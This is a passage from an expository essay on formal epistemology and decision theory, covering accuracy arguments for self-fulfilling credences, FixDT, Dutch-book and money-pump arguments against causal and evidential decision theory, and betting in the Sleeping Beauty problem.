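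The modified accuracy argument can also require negative credences. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when a person's credence in it is above −0.01 and at most 0.5. A credence of −0.01 makes the sentence false and has a penalty of 0.0001, whereas any credence from 0 to 1 has a penalty of at least 0.25. Campbell-Moore adds that the modified arguments can conflict with each other, and that the accuracy argument's results depend on the measure of inaccuracy.

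Campbell-Moore suggests that a person should instead use her current credences to judge how accurate other credences would be. If Alice has credence 0.5 in each proposition, she expects a penalty of 0.5 from her own credences and 0.75 from credences of 0.5 and 1, so she has no reason to become incoherent. But under the Brier penalty, a person with any coherent credences expects those credences to have the lowest penalty. This approach therefore removes the argument for incoherence but doesn't determine which coherent credences Alice should have.

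The pursuit of accuracy leads to trouble even when there is a stable credence. Since the driver's chance of passing is f(*p*), her expected penalty for a single credence *p* is

f(*p*) × (1 − *p*)² + [1 − f(*p*)] × *p*² = [*p* − f(*p*)]² + f(*p*) × [1 − f(*p*)]

The first term on the right measures how far her credence is from the chance. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when the chance is 0.5. At the stable credence of 0.5, her expected penalty is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. If she is certain that she will pass, her chance of passing is 0.8 and her expected penalty is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Her expected penalty is also 0.20 if she is certain that she will fail.

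The stable credence has the highest expected penalty of all. The driver does best on accuracy by being certain either way, although she would then be wrong one time in five and the bookie would make 20 cents per dollar of stake, the most he can ever win from her. If an examiner paid her for forecasting her own result according to the Brier penalty, and her forecast affected her driving as a belief would, she would have an incentive to exaggerate. For Bob the first term is always 0, so by this measure he should be certain of either success or failure, and it doesn't matter which.

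In a stranger case from Greaves, a woman in a garden can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out to play. If she has credence 0 that the child is there, all ten will come out. If she denies what she sees, she incurs a penalty of 1 for that belief but can predict the other ten children perfectly. If she believes what she sees, her expected penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. Under a theory on which people should choose the beliefs with the best expected accuracy, she should therefore deny that the child is there.

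In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein defend the view that accuracy is the fundamental good for beliefs. They distinguish between evaluating a state of belief and evaluating the act of adopting it. The act of denying the child may produce more accuracy overall, but they hold that rational belief depends on how we evaluate states, because beliefs are supposed to fit the world and not the other way round.

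We can apply this distinction to the driver by holding fixed the chance that her credence produces and asking whether some other credence *q* would be more accurate. The expected penalty of *q* is then

[*q* − f(*p*)]² + f(*p*) × [1 − f(*p*)]

The second term no longer depends on which credence we are assessing, so the best *q* is f(*p*), and her credence *p* is acceptable only if f(*p*) = *p*. This is the ratifiability test with accuracy in place of utility. If she is certain that she will pass, her credence doesn't meet this condition, because her certainty gives her a 0.8 chance of passing and a credence of 0.8 would then be more accurate. The bookie can profit on average only from credences that fail the test, so the betting argument fits this test and not the rule of choosing whichever credence would make one most accurate.

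The ratifiability test seems the better guide to rational belief. It explains why the woman in the garden shouldn't deny what she sees, and it counts the driver's certainty as a mistake even though it improves her expected score. But every credence passes the test in Bob's case, and no credence passes in Alice's.

### Suspending judgment and refusing to bet

Campbell-Moore advises that in cases like Alice's the agent "should not bet with his credences". Alice can avoid the loss by refusing to trade at the price that matches her credence. But this gives up the fair-price premise for the propositions that caused the problem, so we can no longer use the Dutch book argument to draw conclusions about her credence in them.

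A similar question arises for the Dutch book argument for Reflection, the principle that people's credences should match their estimates of their own future credences. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) compare several versions of the betting scenario for people who are uncertain what their own credences are. They find that the crucial disagreement is over whether such people are known to act reliably on their credences.

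Alice could also decline to have a precise credence. In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) recommends suspending judgment about what Bowen calls the Probabilistic Liar, where a person's credence in a proposition is evidence about whether it is true (the name refers to the liar paradox, "this sentence is not true"). Campbell-Moore shows that sentences about their own probability are easier to interpret if a person's state of belief can be a set of probability functions, and counts this as a new argument for allowing such states.

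Suppose Alice's state of belief includes every credence from 0 to 1, and she makes a trade only if it is acceptable at every one of them. She won't buy the bet on her promotion at any price above zero or sell it at any price below a dollar, so the bookie can't profit from her.

But her boss still has to either promote her or not. In Campbell-Moore's version of the case, she gets the promotion if and only if she doesn't have a credence of at least 0.5 that she will. If suspending judgment counts as not having such a credence, she will get the promotion. Once she works this out, she should be certain of it, and then she won't get it. Suspending judgment therefore seems to help only if she doesn't work out what follows, or if the boss's rule doesn't cover someone who suspends judgment.

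Before arguing for incoherence, Caie explored a way to avoid this kind of reasoning in *Paradox and Belief* (2011), which keeps the principles of rational belief but allows statements about a person's beliefs to violate classical logic. The argument about Alice assumed that her credence either is at least 0.5 or isn't. On some of the views Caie considers, we can't always assume this. Caie argues that anyone who gives up classical logic because of the liar paradox should also give it up for some statements about belief. This may be a reasonable way to treat a sentence about its own probability, but it is harder to accept for Alice, because whether she gets the promotion is an ordinary fact, and it would become as indeterminate as her credence.

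### Choosing a stable belief by its value

If several beliefs are stable, a person might simply choose the one that leads to the best results. This is the idea of FixDT, or fixed-point decision theory, which Abram Demski has set out and which Scott Garrabrant named. Demski compares such cases to magic that works only for those who believe in it. A person who starts with an ordinary set of credences has already settled whether the magic will work for her. FixDT therefore starts one step earlier, with a function *b* that takes any credences she might adopt and returns the credences that would be warranted if she adopted them. She must then meet two requirements:

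1. Her credences must be a fixed point of *b*, meaning that *b*(*p*) = *p*.
2. Among the fixed points, she must choose the one with the highest expected utility.

If Bob wants to get across the chasm, he should be certain that he will. But the driver should have credence 0.5 however much she wants to pass, so FixDT doesn't permit wishful thinking in general. Under FixDT, a person's desires can decide only between beliefs that would each be correct if she held them.

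Alice's rule has no fixed point, because the chance jumps from 1 to 0 without passing through the values in between. FixDT excludes such jumps by requiring *b* to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point. The requirement applies to Alice's expectations, not to her boss's actual rule, and Demski suggests thinking of it as a limit on her self-knowledge. Suppose she treats her chance of promotion as falling steadily from 1 at a credence of 0.49 to 0 at a credence of 0.51. A credence of 0.5 then gives a chance of 0.5, so it is stable. But if the boss's rule really has a sharp cutoff, a bookie who can read her credence exactly will still win 50 cents from her.

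FixDT can also apply to acts. For example, a machine's motor might run whenever the machine is confident that it will. "The motor will run" and "the motor won't run" are both stable beliefs, so the machine chooses what to do by choosing the more valuable belief. This goes further than Joyce's account of self-fulfilling beliefs about one's decisions, because in this case choosing a belief is the decision.

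The hardest question for FixDT is how anyone could learn which beliefs are stable. Suppose a jumper's chance of success is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, where *p* is her credence that she will succeed. Her stable credences, those equal to the resulting chance, are 0, 0.5 and 1. A credence of 0.6 gives her a chance of about 0.65, and a credence of 0.4 gives her a chance of about 0.35. So if her credence is slightly away from 0.5, learning from her results moves it further away, towards 0 or 1. FixDT might still recommend 0.5 if she had some separate reason to want an even chance.

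Demski treats a person's beliefs as prices in a market where traders bet on rival hypotheses. At a price of 0.6, traders who bet on the jumper's success gain about five cents per dollar staked on average, and their buying moves the price towards 1. A trader who tries to hold the price at exactly 0.5 can expect no profit on average, and Demski argues that such a trader will eventually go broke. Betting can therefore lead a person to stable beliefs that attract nearby credences, but not reliably to stable beliefs that repel them.

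She also can't discover a stable belief just by trying it out, because the first requirement forbids her to hold any belief that is unstable according to her own *b*. Bob is in this position if he thinks his chance is 10% whatever he believes. Certainty would get him across, but by his own *b* the only permissible credence is 0.1. He might still discover his mistake by watching more confident people jump, if he could tell that they succeeded because of their confidence.

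## Can bets extract money from causal decision theorists?

Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) leave Newcomb's problem with less money than followers of evidential decision theory (EDT), but still with more than they brought. Nobody can profit by charging them to play, because someone who expects to take both boxes will pay no more than she expects to find in them. The case against CDT would be stronger if its followers handed over money they could have kept. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that leads them to do this.

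### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers a woman two boxes at $1 each. She may buy at most one. Yesterday he predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he predicted she would not buy. They both think his prediction is 75% likely to be right, and she has no coin or other random device whose result he couldn't foresee. Her utility is linear in money.

| | Predicted first box | Predicted second box | Predicted neither |
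|---|---|---|---|
| Buys first box | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buys second box | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buys neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If she buys the first box, it contains $3 only if the seller predicted wrongly. Her expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of $0.25, and the second box is no better. Under EDT she should buy neither.

Under CDT she should value each box by her present credences about the prediction, which she can't change. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be her credences that he predicted the first box, the second box and neither. Then

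P(money in first box) = *p*₂ + *p*₀

P(money in second box) = *p*₁ + *p*₀

These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. That box is worth at least ½ × $3 = $1.50 to her, which is $0.50 more than it costs. So according to CDT, she should buy a box whatever she thinks the seller predicted. She knows in advance that once she has paid, she will agree with the seller that the box she chose is probably empty.

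The seller can profit even if his predictions are only slightly better than chance. If he predicts which box she will buy with 55% accuracy and puts $2.10 in the other one, her credences give at least one box an expected value of $1.05 or more. But the box she buys contains only 0.45 × $2.10, or about 95 cents, on average. Many people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

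### Paying to avoid the offer

In a longer version, the seller makes his prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he lets the woman pay $0.20 to cancel the offer. She can't bind herself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday, but she knows that she will buy a box if she gets the chance. On Monday she treats that purchase like any other future event and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so she pays the $0.20. If she had refused both offers, she would have been 20 cents better off wherever the $3 was.

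A simpler scheme, selling her a box and then charging her a fee to take it back, would fail if she foresaw that she would return the box, because she wouldn't buy it. The Monday payment works even though she knows everything that will happen. The seller doesn't need to know more than she does either, since a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes without telling him what is inside.

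Paying on Monday is sensible, given what she will do on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if she knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday. Any fault therefore lies in Tuesday's purchase, though the sure loss makes the problem more vivid.

The woman can avoid the sure loss by following on Tuesday whichever policy she would have committed to on Monday. Buying nothing is a better policy than paying to cancel, so she would keep her 20 cents. But this rule doesn't help with the original offer, where she makes only one choice. It can also make an important choice depend on whether there was an earlier, trivial one. Suppose another woman decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor observes her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday she would have committed to taking one box, because she could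 still have influenced the prediction, so under this rule she takes one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint, she would have had no decision to make before the prediction and would have taken both boxes.

### Which steps need linear utility?

Whether she buys on Tuesday does depend on the shape of her utility curve. If she is evenly divided between the boxes and sure that the seller expected her to buy one, each box gives her an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1. With logarithmic utility, she will accept this gamble as long as she has more than $2. She would refuse if a lost dollar mattered more than twice as much to her as a gained one. The seller could improve the offer, but at 75% accuracy he can't profit if he puts $4 or more in a box. So for her to buy, her utility only needs to be roughly linear over a few dollars.

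On Monday, disliking risk makes her more willing to pay to cancel the offer, because she is comparing a small certain loss with a three-in-four chance of losing $1 and a one-in-four chance of gaining $2. With $100 and logarithmic utility, she would pay up to about 26 cents, one cent more than the expected loss. Someone who liked risk enough would rather face Tuesday's gamble.

We only need to assume that she prefers more money to less to conclude that paying the 20 cents leaves her worse off than refusing both offers. The complaint about Tuesday's purchase, however, relies on an average, and EDT and CDT disagree about which average should guide her.

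### Ratifiability, indecision and coins

None of the woman's three options is ratifiable. If she supposes she will buy one box, she becomes at least 75% confident that the other contains $3. If she supposes she will buy neither, she becomes at least 75% confident that both contain $3.

She can still reach an equilibrium by deliberating, with credence ½ that she will buy the first box and ½ that she will buy the second. She then thinks each box has at least an even chance of containing $3, so she expects to gain at least $0.50 from buying either one. Buying neither would gain her nothing, and she is certain she won't do that. But once she buys a box, she can expect to lose $0.25, because the seller has probably foreseen which one she would buy. The traveller in Damascus was in a similar position, since she valued each city at 4.5 but could expect only about 0.56. Joyce holds that a person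 at equilibrium may choose any of the options she is undecided between. If he is right, ratification does not remove the expected loss.

The woman does benefit if the seller can't foresee how she will settle her indecision. Suppose she can let a coin choose the box, and he can't predict how it will land. At least one box contains $3, so she has at least an even chance of finding $3 and gains at least $0.50 on average. Under EDT, she should also toss the coin.

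Schwarz argues in *More troublesome sequential choices* that she doesn't need a coin. He thinks she can't rationally decide on any of the three options, and so should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

If the seller can foresee it, Schwarz thinks the problem has no equilibrium. His test values a state of indecision by what the woman can expect from being in it. Here she can expect to lose $0.25, so buying either box looks better to her than staying undecided. Skyrms's model values the same state at the average value of the two purchases, calculated from her present credences, so it counts as an equilibrium. Her winnings are the same on either account. Schwarz doesn't find it appealing to say that buying a box is right, but he could understand the view that rationality permits and forbids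 nothing here. Paying 20 cents on Monday would then be a reasonable precaution for someone who knew she was inclined to buy a box.

The seller can also take precautions against the coin. He might leave both boxes empty if he predicts that she will toss one. Then tossing the coin isn't ratifiable either, because if she supposes that she tosses it, she would rather buy nothing. But under ordinary CDT she might still avoid a loss, because she will keep her dollar if she thinks he has probably left both boxes empty. The seller would do better to watch her and remove the money if he sees her toss a coin. Tossing it would then *cause* her to lose, so she won't toss it, and she faces the original offer again. Some agents can't be unpredictable anyway, such as Oesterheld and Conitzer's example of a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read.

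They also suggest changing how a causal decision theorist handles uncertainty. She could consider several sets of credences instead of one, including some by which the first box is probably empty and some by which the second is. If she judges each option by the set that gives it the lowest expected value, she will buy neither box, but she will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The drawback is that she must turn down both purchases while knowing that at least one would make her $2.

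### A contract bought before the choice and sold during it

Abram Demski, who set out FixDT, has a more general argument, which applies to anyone for whom CDT and EDT assign different values to an act she might really do. A bookie sells her a contract on the act before she decides and buys it back while she is deciding.

At her equilibrium, the traveller's credence that she will stay in Damascus is 0.5625. CDT values staying at 4.5, because she is 55% confident that Death is there. EDT values it at 1, because her confidence would be 90% if she learned she was staying. The bookie's contract is void if she goes to Aleppo. If she stays, it pays 4.5 minus what staying turns out to be worth, so she gains 4.5 if she dies and loses 5.5 if she survives. The amounts are in units of utility, and we can imagine that the payments go to or from her family.

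Before she decides, she takes into account what staying would indicate about Death, and values the contract at

0.5625 × (0.9 × 4.5 − 0.1 × 5.5) = 0.5625 × 3.5 ≈ 1.97

She is therefore happy to pay 1 for it. While she is deciding, CDT tells her to ignore that evidence, and if she stays, the contract is worth

0.55 × 4.5 − 0.45 × 5.5 = 0

The contract is void if she goes. Whichever city she is considering, she does better to sell the contract back for 0.5, so she loses 0.5 whatever happens. In general, the contract on an act A is worth P(A) times the difference between U(A) and V(A) before the decision, and nothing during it. If V(A) is higher than U(A), the bookie reverses the payments.

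As described so far, this Dutch book fails if the traveller knows that she will sell the contract back for 0.5, because she then won't pay 1 for it. In an earlier version of the argument, Demski avoids this by having the bookie make the second offer whether or not she accepts the first. If she hasn't bought the contract, taking the second offer means she owes its payments herself. She foresees that she will accept, and beforehand she expects this to cost her about 1.97 − 0.5 = 1.47. Buying the contract for 1 limits her loss to 0.5, so the purchase serves the same purpose as the 20 cents on Monday.

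The argument assumes that the act has a positive probability. If a woman in Newcomb's problem is certain that she will take both boxes, CDT and EDT agree about the value of doing so, and she will pay nothing for a contract on taking one. Demski accepts this limit but replies that real people are seldom certain what they will do, and that CDT is meant to guide them too.

A critic can also object that the probability of A may come from accidents. Suppose a woman is sure to choose B, but there is a small chance that she will do A by accident. That chance gives a contract on A its value. She may still slip when she chooses B, so she has a reason to keep the contract, and the bookie gets nothing from her. Demski answers that CDT would still recommend selling, even if a sensible person wouldn't sell. But a causal decision theorist could say that the woman controls her choice, and that a slip is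 a possible consequence of it. On that description, CDT doesn't recommend selling.

The other assumption is that the bets do not affect the choice. A contract on an act can give someone a reason to do it, and can also change what the act indicates. Suppose a woman would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had scrambled her brain. If a bookie pays her enough to make that path the better one, taking it is no longer a sign of a ray. Demski avoids this by keeping the bets very small, which in his version of this example reduces the bookie's profit to less than a millionth of a unit. He admits that small bets can still affect the choice when two acts are exactly tied. The traveller's options are tied, but the contract doesn't favour either city, because it is worth nothing to her while she decides.

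A causal decision theorist might also say that the traveller is answering a different question each time she sets a price. Before the decision she is forecasting how staying would turn out, and during it she is asking what staying would bring about. That explains why the prices differ, but she still loses 0.5. Demski thinks that the two ways of valuing an act ought to agree whenever there is some chance that the agent will do it, but he doesn't conclude that EDT is correct.

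### Insurance on the prediction

Arif Ahmed makes a similar complaint about CDT. A person who follows CDT ignores what her act would indicate about the past while she is choosing, but once she has acted, she uses this evidence in later decisions. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, concludes that one can therefore construct a series of choices in which following CDT guarantees a loss.

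In a case called Psycho Insurance, a woman may press a button. Pressing it costs her $1 if a reliable predictor predicted that she would press it, and earns her $1 if he predicted that she wouldn't. Afterwards, before she learns the result, she may bet that the prediction was accurate. The bet earns her $0.50 if it was and costs her $1.50 if it wasn't.

| | Predicted that she would press | Predicted that she would not |
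|---|---|---|
| Presses and bets | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Presses, does not bet | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Does not press, bets | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Does neither | $0 | $0 |

She trusts the predictor, so she will take the bet whatever she does first. Let *q* be her credence that he predicted she would press. Given that she will bet, pressing is worth −0.50 and not pressing is worth 0.50 − 2*q*. If *q* is above one half, CDT tells her to press, and she is then certain to lose 50 cents that she could have kept by neither pressing nor betting. This argument hardly depends on linear utility, because if she is nearly certain that he predicted she would press, she is choosing between losing $0.50 and almost certainly losing $1.50.

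Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that *q* shouldn't stay above one half. Both pressing and not pressing are ratifiable, as was taking either box from the benevolent predictor. Not pressing is better, since she can then expect to gain 50 cents. Schwarz favours a version of CDT on which she should choose the best equilibrium, so she never suffers the loss. But in Skyrms's model, if *q* starts above one half, deliberation makes her ever more confident that she will press. The defence works only if a causal decision theorist can justify using the value an option would have once it was chosen to help select between equilibria.

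Schwarz also suggests that pressing may not be ratifiable after all. Suppose the woman is sure that she will press and that the predictor foresaw it. If she had not pressed, she might still have believed that he had predicted she would press. She would then have thought him mistaken, declined the bet and broken even, which is better than losing 50 cents. This argument depends on what she would have believed if she hadn't pressed, and Schwarz grants that this isn't obvious.

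Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance involves no loss, but it challenges the dominance argument for taking both boxes. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw that the woman would take it alone. Afterwards, she must bet on whether he was right. If she bets that he was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that he was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

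| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bets he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

She will bet that he was right, because she trusts him. But if she takes both boxes and bets this way, she gets $25, whereas taking one box and betting the other way would have got her $75 for certain. If she takes one box and bets that he was right, she gets $50 less than if she had done the opposite both times, whatever he predicted. Ahmed argues that if it is wrong to choose an act that one knows to be worse than some alternative, it should also be wrong to make a series of choices that one knows to be worse than some alternative series. If so, CDT violates the principle that supports taking both boxes.

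In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz rejects the extended principle because a person controls only what she does now. She should treat her later choice like someone else's, and two prisoners who betray each other don't act irrationally just because another pair of acts would have been better for both.

Being able to commit to a whole series of acts can even be a disadvantage. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* adds the option of tossing an unpredictable coin to decide how many boxes to take. If the woman could settle both choices in advance, CDT would have her toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, for an average of $75. If she makes the choices one at a time, she can take one box, bet that he was right and expect $125. She does better this way because the predictor is then more likely to have filled the box.

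Gallow describes a case that is harder for this defence. A woman takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A predictor has put nothing in the box he foresaw her ending up with, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the remaining one. Suppose she takes A. If he foresaw that she would keep it, B contains $100, and swapping is better by $100 − $60 = $40. If he foresaw that she would swap it for B, A contains the bill, and swapping is again better by $40. According to CDT, she should therefore swap, whichever box she takes. If she does, and the predictor is never wrong, she always loses $60, whereas someone who keeps the first box loses nothing. Ratifiability doesn't help when she decides whether to swap, because swapping is the only ratifiable option.

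Gallow compares the causal decision theorist's earlier and later selves to people whose separately rational choices leave them all worse off. Schwarz objects that both selves want the largest total payoff, and that people who share an aim don't end up in such conflicts. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has put a bill in the first box for followers of CDT and nothing for followers of EDT. This is a fair account of how she loses money, but Schwarz admits that paying $60 to swap whichever box one has taken seems odd.

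### Bets on the laws of nature

In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the distant past can serve as the predictor, because together they fix what everyone will do. Ahmed used this to construct bets against CDT, and Adam Elga turned the problem into a proof in "Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist" (2022). Fusco restates it in "Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist."

Suppose a woman is very confident that D, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature, is true. In one problem, she wins a prize if she raises her hand and D is true, or if she keeps it down and D is false. It seems obvious that she should raise it. In another problem, let H be the proposition that the past was such that, if D is true, she raises her hand. She gets a large sum *m* if H is true, and also a small sum *t* if she keeps her hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with the past in place of the opaque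 box, so CDT should imply that she ought to keep her hand down.

Elga shows that CDT can't give both answers if the probabilities are the same in both problems. D and H together imply that she raises her hand, and D without H implies that she doesn't, so two of the probabilities below are zero.

| | D and H | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
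| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

Raising her hand is better in the bet on D only if *a* > *d* + *f*. In the other problem, raising her hand is worth *m*(*a* + *b*) and keeping it down is worth *md* + *t*. If keeping it down is better no matter how small *t* is, then *a* + *b* is no greater than *d*. But then *a* is no greater than *d* either, which contradicts *a* > *d* + *f*.

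Fusco answers that the woman can start both problems with the same credences but have different ones by the time she acts. Because the prizes differ, deliberation changes her credences differently in each problem. In the bet on D she becomes confident that she will raise her hand, and so that H is true, while in the other problem she becomes confident that she will keep it down, and so that H is false. Elga's proof applies only if her credences are the same in both problems when she acts.

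Fusco illustrates this with a woman who is 75% confident that she will stay in Hoboken rather than take the bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he predicted that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he predicted that she would go. Staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75, so in Skyrms's model she ends up certain that she will stay. In a separate problem, she has $20 in her bank account if the predictor predicted that she would stay, and she can collect $5 by going to Secaucus. Going is better by $5 whatever he predicted, so she ends up certain that she will go.

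If a woman faces both of Elga's problems at once, her prizes add up. Keeping her hand down still dominates if *t* is larger than the prize for the bet on D. Otherwise she has to weigh one prize against the other, and CDT doesn't determine in advance which option she should choose.

The reply shows that Elga's proof relies on an assumption that causal decision theorists can reject, but it doesn't fully explain why CDT favours betting on D. Suppose the woman has become nearly certain that she will raise her hand and that D and H are true. To compare her options, she must ask what would be true if she kept her hand down. If we hold the past fixed, H would still be true, so D would be false, she would still win the prize, and raising her hand would have no advantage. If we hold the laws fixed instead, raising it is clearly better, but in Newcomb's problem CDT needs to hold the past fixed. Fusco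 doesn't think the practical question depends on settling whether the past or the laws would have been different, but we can't compare the two values in the bet on D without some answer.

According to Fusco, Joyce replied in 2016 to Ahmed's bets on laws by arguing that if D is true, the woman isn't really facing a decision, because one of her apparent options is impossible. She can therefore consider only the cases where D is false, however probable D is. When she faces both problems at once, keeping her hand down is better in all of those cases. But if she applies the same rule to the bet on D alone, she should bet against D, a theory she is almost certain is true. A bookie who shared her confidence would gladly offer her that bet. Applying the rule consistently therefore has a serious drawback, which Joyce's reply makes acceptable only to those who agree that determinism would leave her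 with nothing to decide.

In 2021, Sandgren and Williamson proposed Selective Causal Decision Theory, another way to handle predetermined choices. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon grants that the theory avoids Ahmed's counterexamples but doubts that it still recommends taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem.

### What does losing money prove?

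Causal decision theorists say that one-boxers are rich because they had better boxes to choose from. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer can't use this defence, because she could have kept her dollar whatever the boxes contained. But she can point out that at least one box contains $3, so a friend who had looked inside would never advise her to buy nothing.

In Newcomb's problem, the friend's advice is the same whatever he sees, so the woman can follow it without hearing it. In the seller's case, he would tell her to buy a particular box, but she doesn't know which. She can therefore accept the friend's argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes and still refuse to buy one of the seller's. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. The offer is strong evidence against always maximising U by one's present credences, but weaker evidence against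 taking both of Newcomb's boxes. Gallow's swaps challenge the dominance argument more directly, because swapping is better whatever the predictor did.

Followers of EDT can also end up poorer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which a woman sees how a fair coin has landed and then says "up" or "down". A demon hears her and guesses how the coin landed. He can't see it, but he has already predicted, almost perfectly, what she would say after heads and after tails. If he expects the same word either way, or her word surprises him, he guesses at random. Her payoffs are in units of utility:

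| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, says "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "up". After tails, "down" gets her 44 if the demon predicted it, while "up" gets her an average of 34 if he predicted that, so EDT recommends "down". But then the demon learns from her word how the coin landed, and she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

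On Gallow's version of CDT, she should say "up" after tails as well, because the amounts it would get her under the two predictions add up to 34 + 40 = 74, compared with 22 + 44 = 66 for "down". The demon then learns nothing and guesses at random, so she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127. Some other causal theories agree with EDT here, some permit either word, and on Joyce's view the answer depends on how likely she first thinks she is to say each.

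Weatherson doesn't take this to refute EDT. The two theories disagree only after tails, and the 400 payoff doesn't affect what either recommends there. Yet if that payoff were below 60, EDT would have the higher average. CDT's extra money comes from what the demon does after heads, when both theories give the same advice. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't consistently argue from average wealth in Newcomb's problem.

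In this game, followers of EDT win less than they could have, but they don't hand over money they could have kept. Other cases are closer to the Adversarial Offer. In one by Ian Wells, which Weatherson discusses, a follower of EDT pays to prevent herself from making a choice later, much as the buyer pays on Monday. Ahmed objects that the comparison is unfair because followers of the two theories expect different things of their later selves. Weatherson replies that they also expect different things of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, so the same objection would undermine the argument that one-boxers are richer. Conitzer has also constructed a Dutch book against followers of EDT in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

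*Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions behind the charges of inconsistency over time, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge. If so, a sure loss across several choices can't by itself decide between CDT and EDT. The expected loss in the Adversarial Offer is still a problem for orthodox CDT, because that case involves only one choice.

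## What do bets show in the Sleeping Beauty problem?

Experimenters put a woman called Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings feel the same to her, and she knows these rules in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

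Adam Elga argued in 2000 that Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes should be one third, and David Lewis replied in 2001 that it should be one half. Philosophers call the two camps thirders and halfers. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) gives the usual argument for one third, which is that over many repetitions of the experiment, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads. (*De se* beliefs are beliefs about who one is and what time it is.) The usual argument for one half is that her credence was one half on Sunday, and waking tells her nothing new because she always knew she would wake at least once.

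The price Beauty should pay for a bet on tails depends on how she makes decisions as well as on her credence in tails. A thirder should pay more than a halfer who makes decisions the same way, but bets alone may not settle which of them is right.

### One bet, four prices

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, a bookie offers her a bet that costs *x* and pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Her utility is linear in money and she cares about her total winnings. After tails, she gets the same offer twice. Her beliefs, desires and way of deciding are the same on both days, so whatever leads her to accept now will presumably lead her to accept on the other day. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, therefore treats her as certain that she will choose the same way both times. Her choice now is evidence about the other choice but doesn't influence it, because Tuesday's choice can't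 change Monday's, and by Tuesday she has forgotten what she chose on Monday.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), she counts only what accepting the bet now would cause, which is a gain of 1 − *x* after tails and a loss of *x* after heads. If *t* is her credence in tails, the bet is worth *t* − *x*, so a halfer will pay up to 1/2 and a thirder up to 2/3.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), accepting now also indicates that she gains 1 − *x* on the other day if the coin landed tails. The bet is then worth

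*t* × 2(1 − *x*) − (1 − *t*) × *x*

For a halfer this comes to 1 − 3*x*/2, which is zero when *x* is 2/3. For a thirder it comes to 4/3 − 5*x*/3, which is zero when *x* is 4/5.

| | Highest price under CDT | Highest price under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder | 2/3 | 4/5 |

We can compare these prices with the price at which she would expect, on Sunday, to break even by always accepting. She has an even chance of losing *x* once and an even chance of gaining 1 − *x* twice, so that price is 2/3. At 60 cents, always accepting would gain her 10 cents on average, but a halfer who follows CDT refuses. At 75 cents, it would lose her 12.5 cents on average, but a thirder who follows EDT accepts.

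Beauty will pay 2/3 for the bet on tails only if she counts the extra awakening exactly once. The CDT thirder counts it in her credence, and the EDT halfer counts it in the payoffs. The EDT thirder counts it in both and the CDT halfer in neither, so neither of them pays 2/3. A psychologist who saw Beauty pay 2/3 couldn't tell whether her credence in tails was 2/3 or 1/2, even though her utility is linear in money and the bet doesn't affect the coin.

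### From a bad price to a sure loss

In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock used the price at which CDT halfers bet to construct a Dutch book against them. Briggs later constructed one against EDT thirders. In both, the bookie offers one bet on Sunday and another at every awakening.

| | Hitchcock: heads | Hitchcock: tails | Briggs: heads | Briggs: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | +15 | +15 | −15 |
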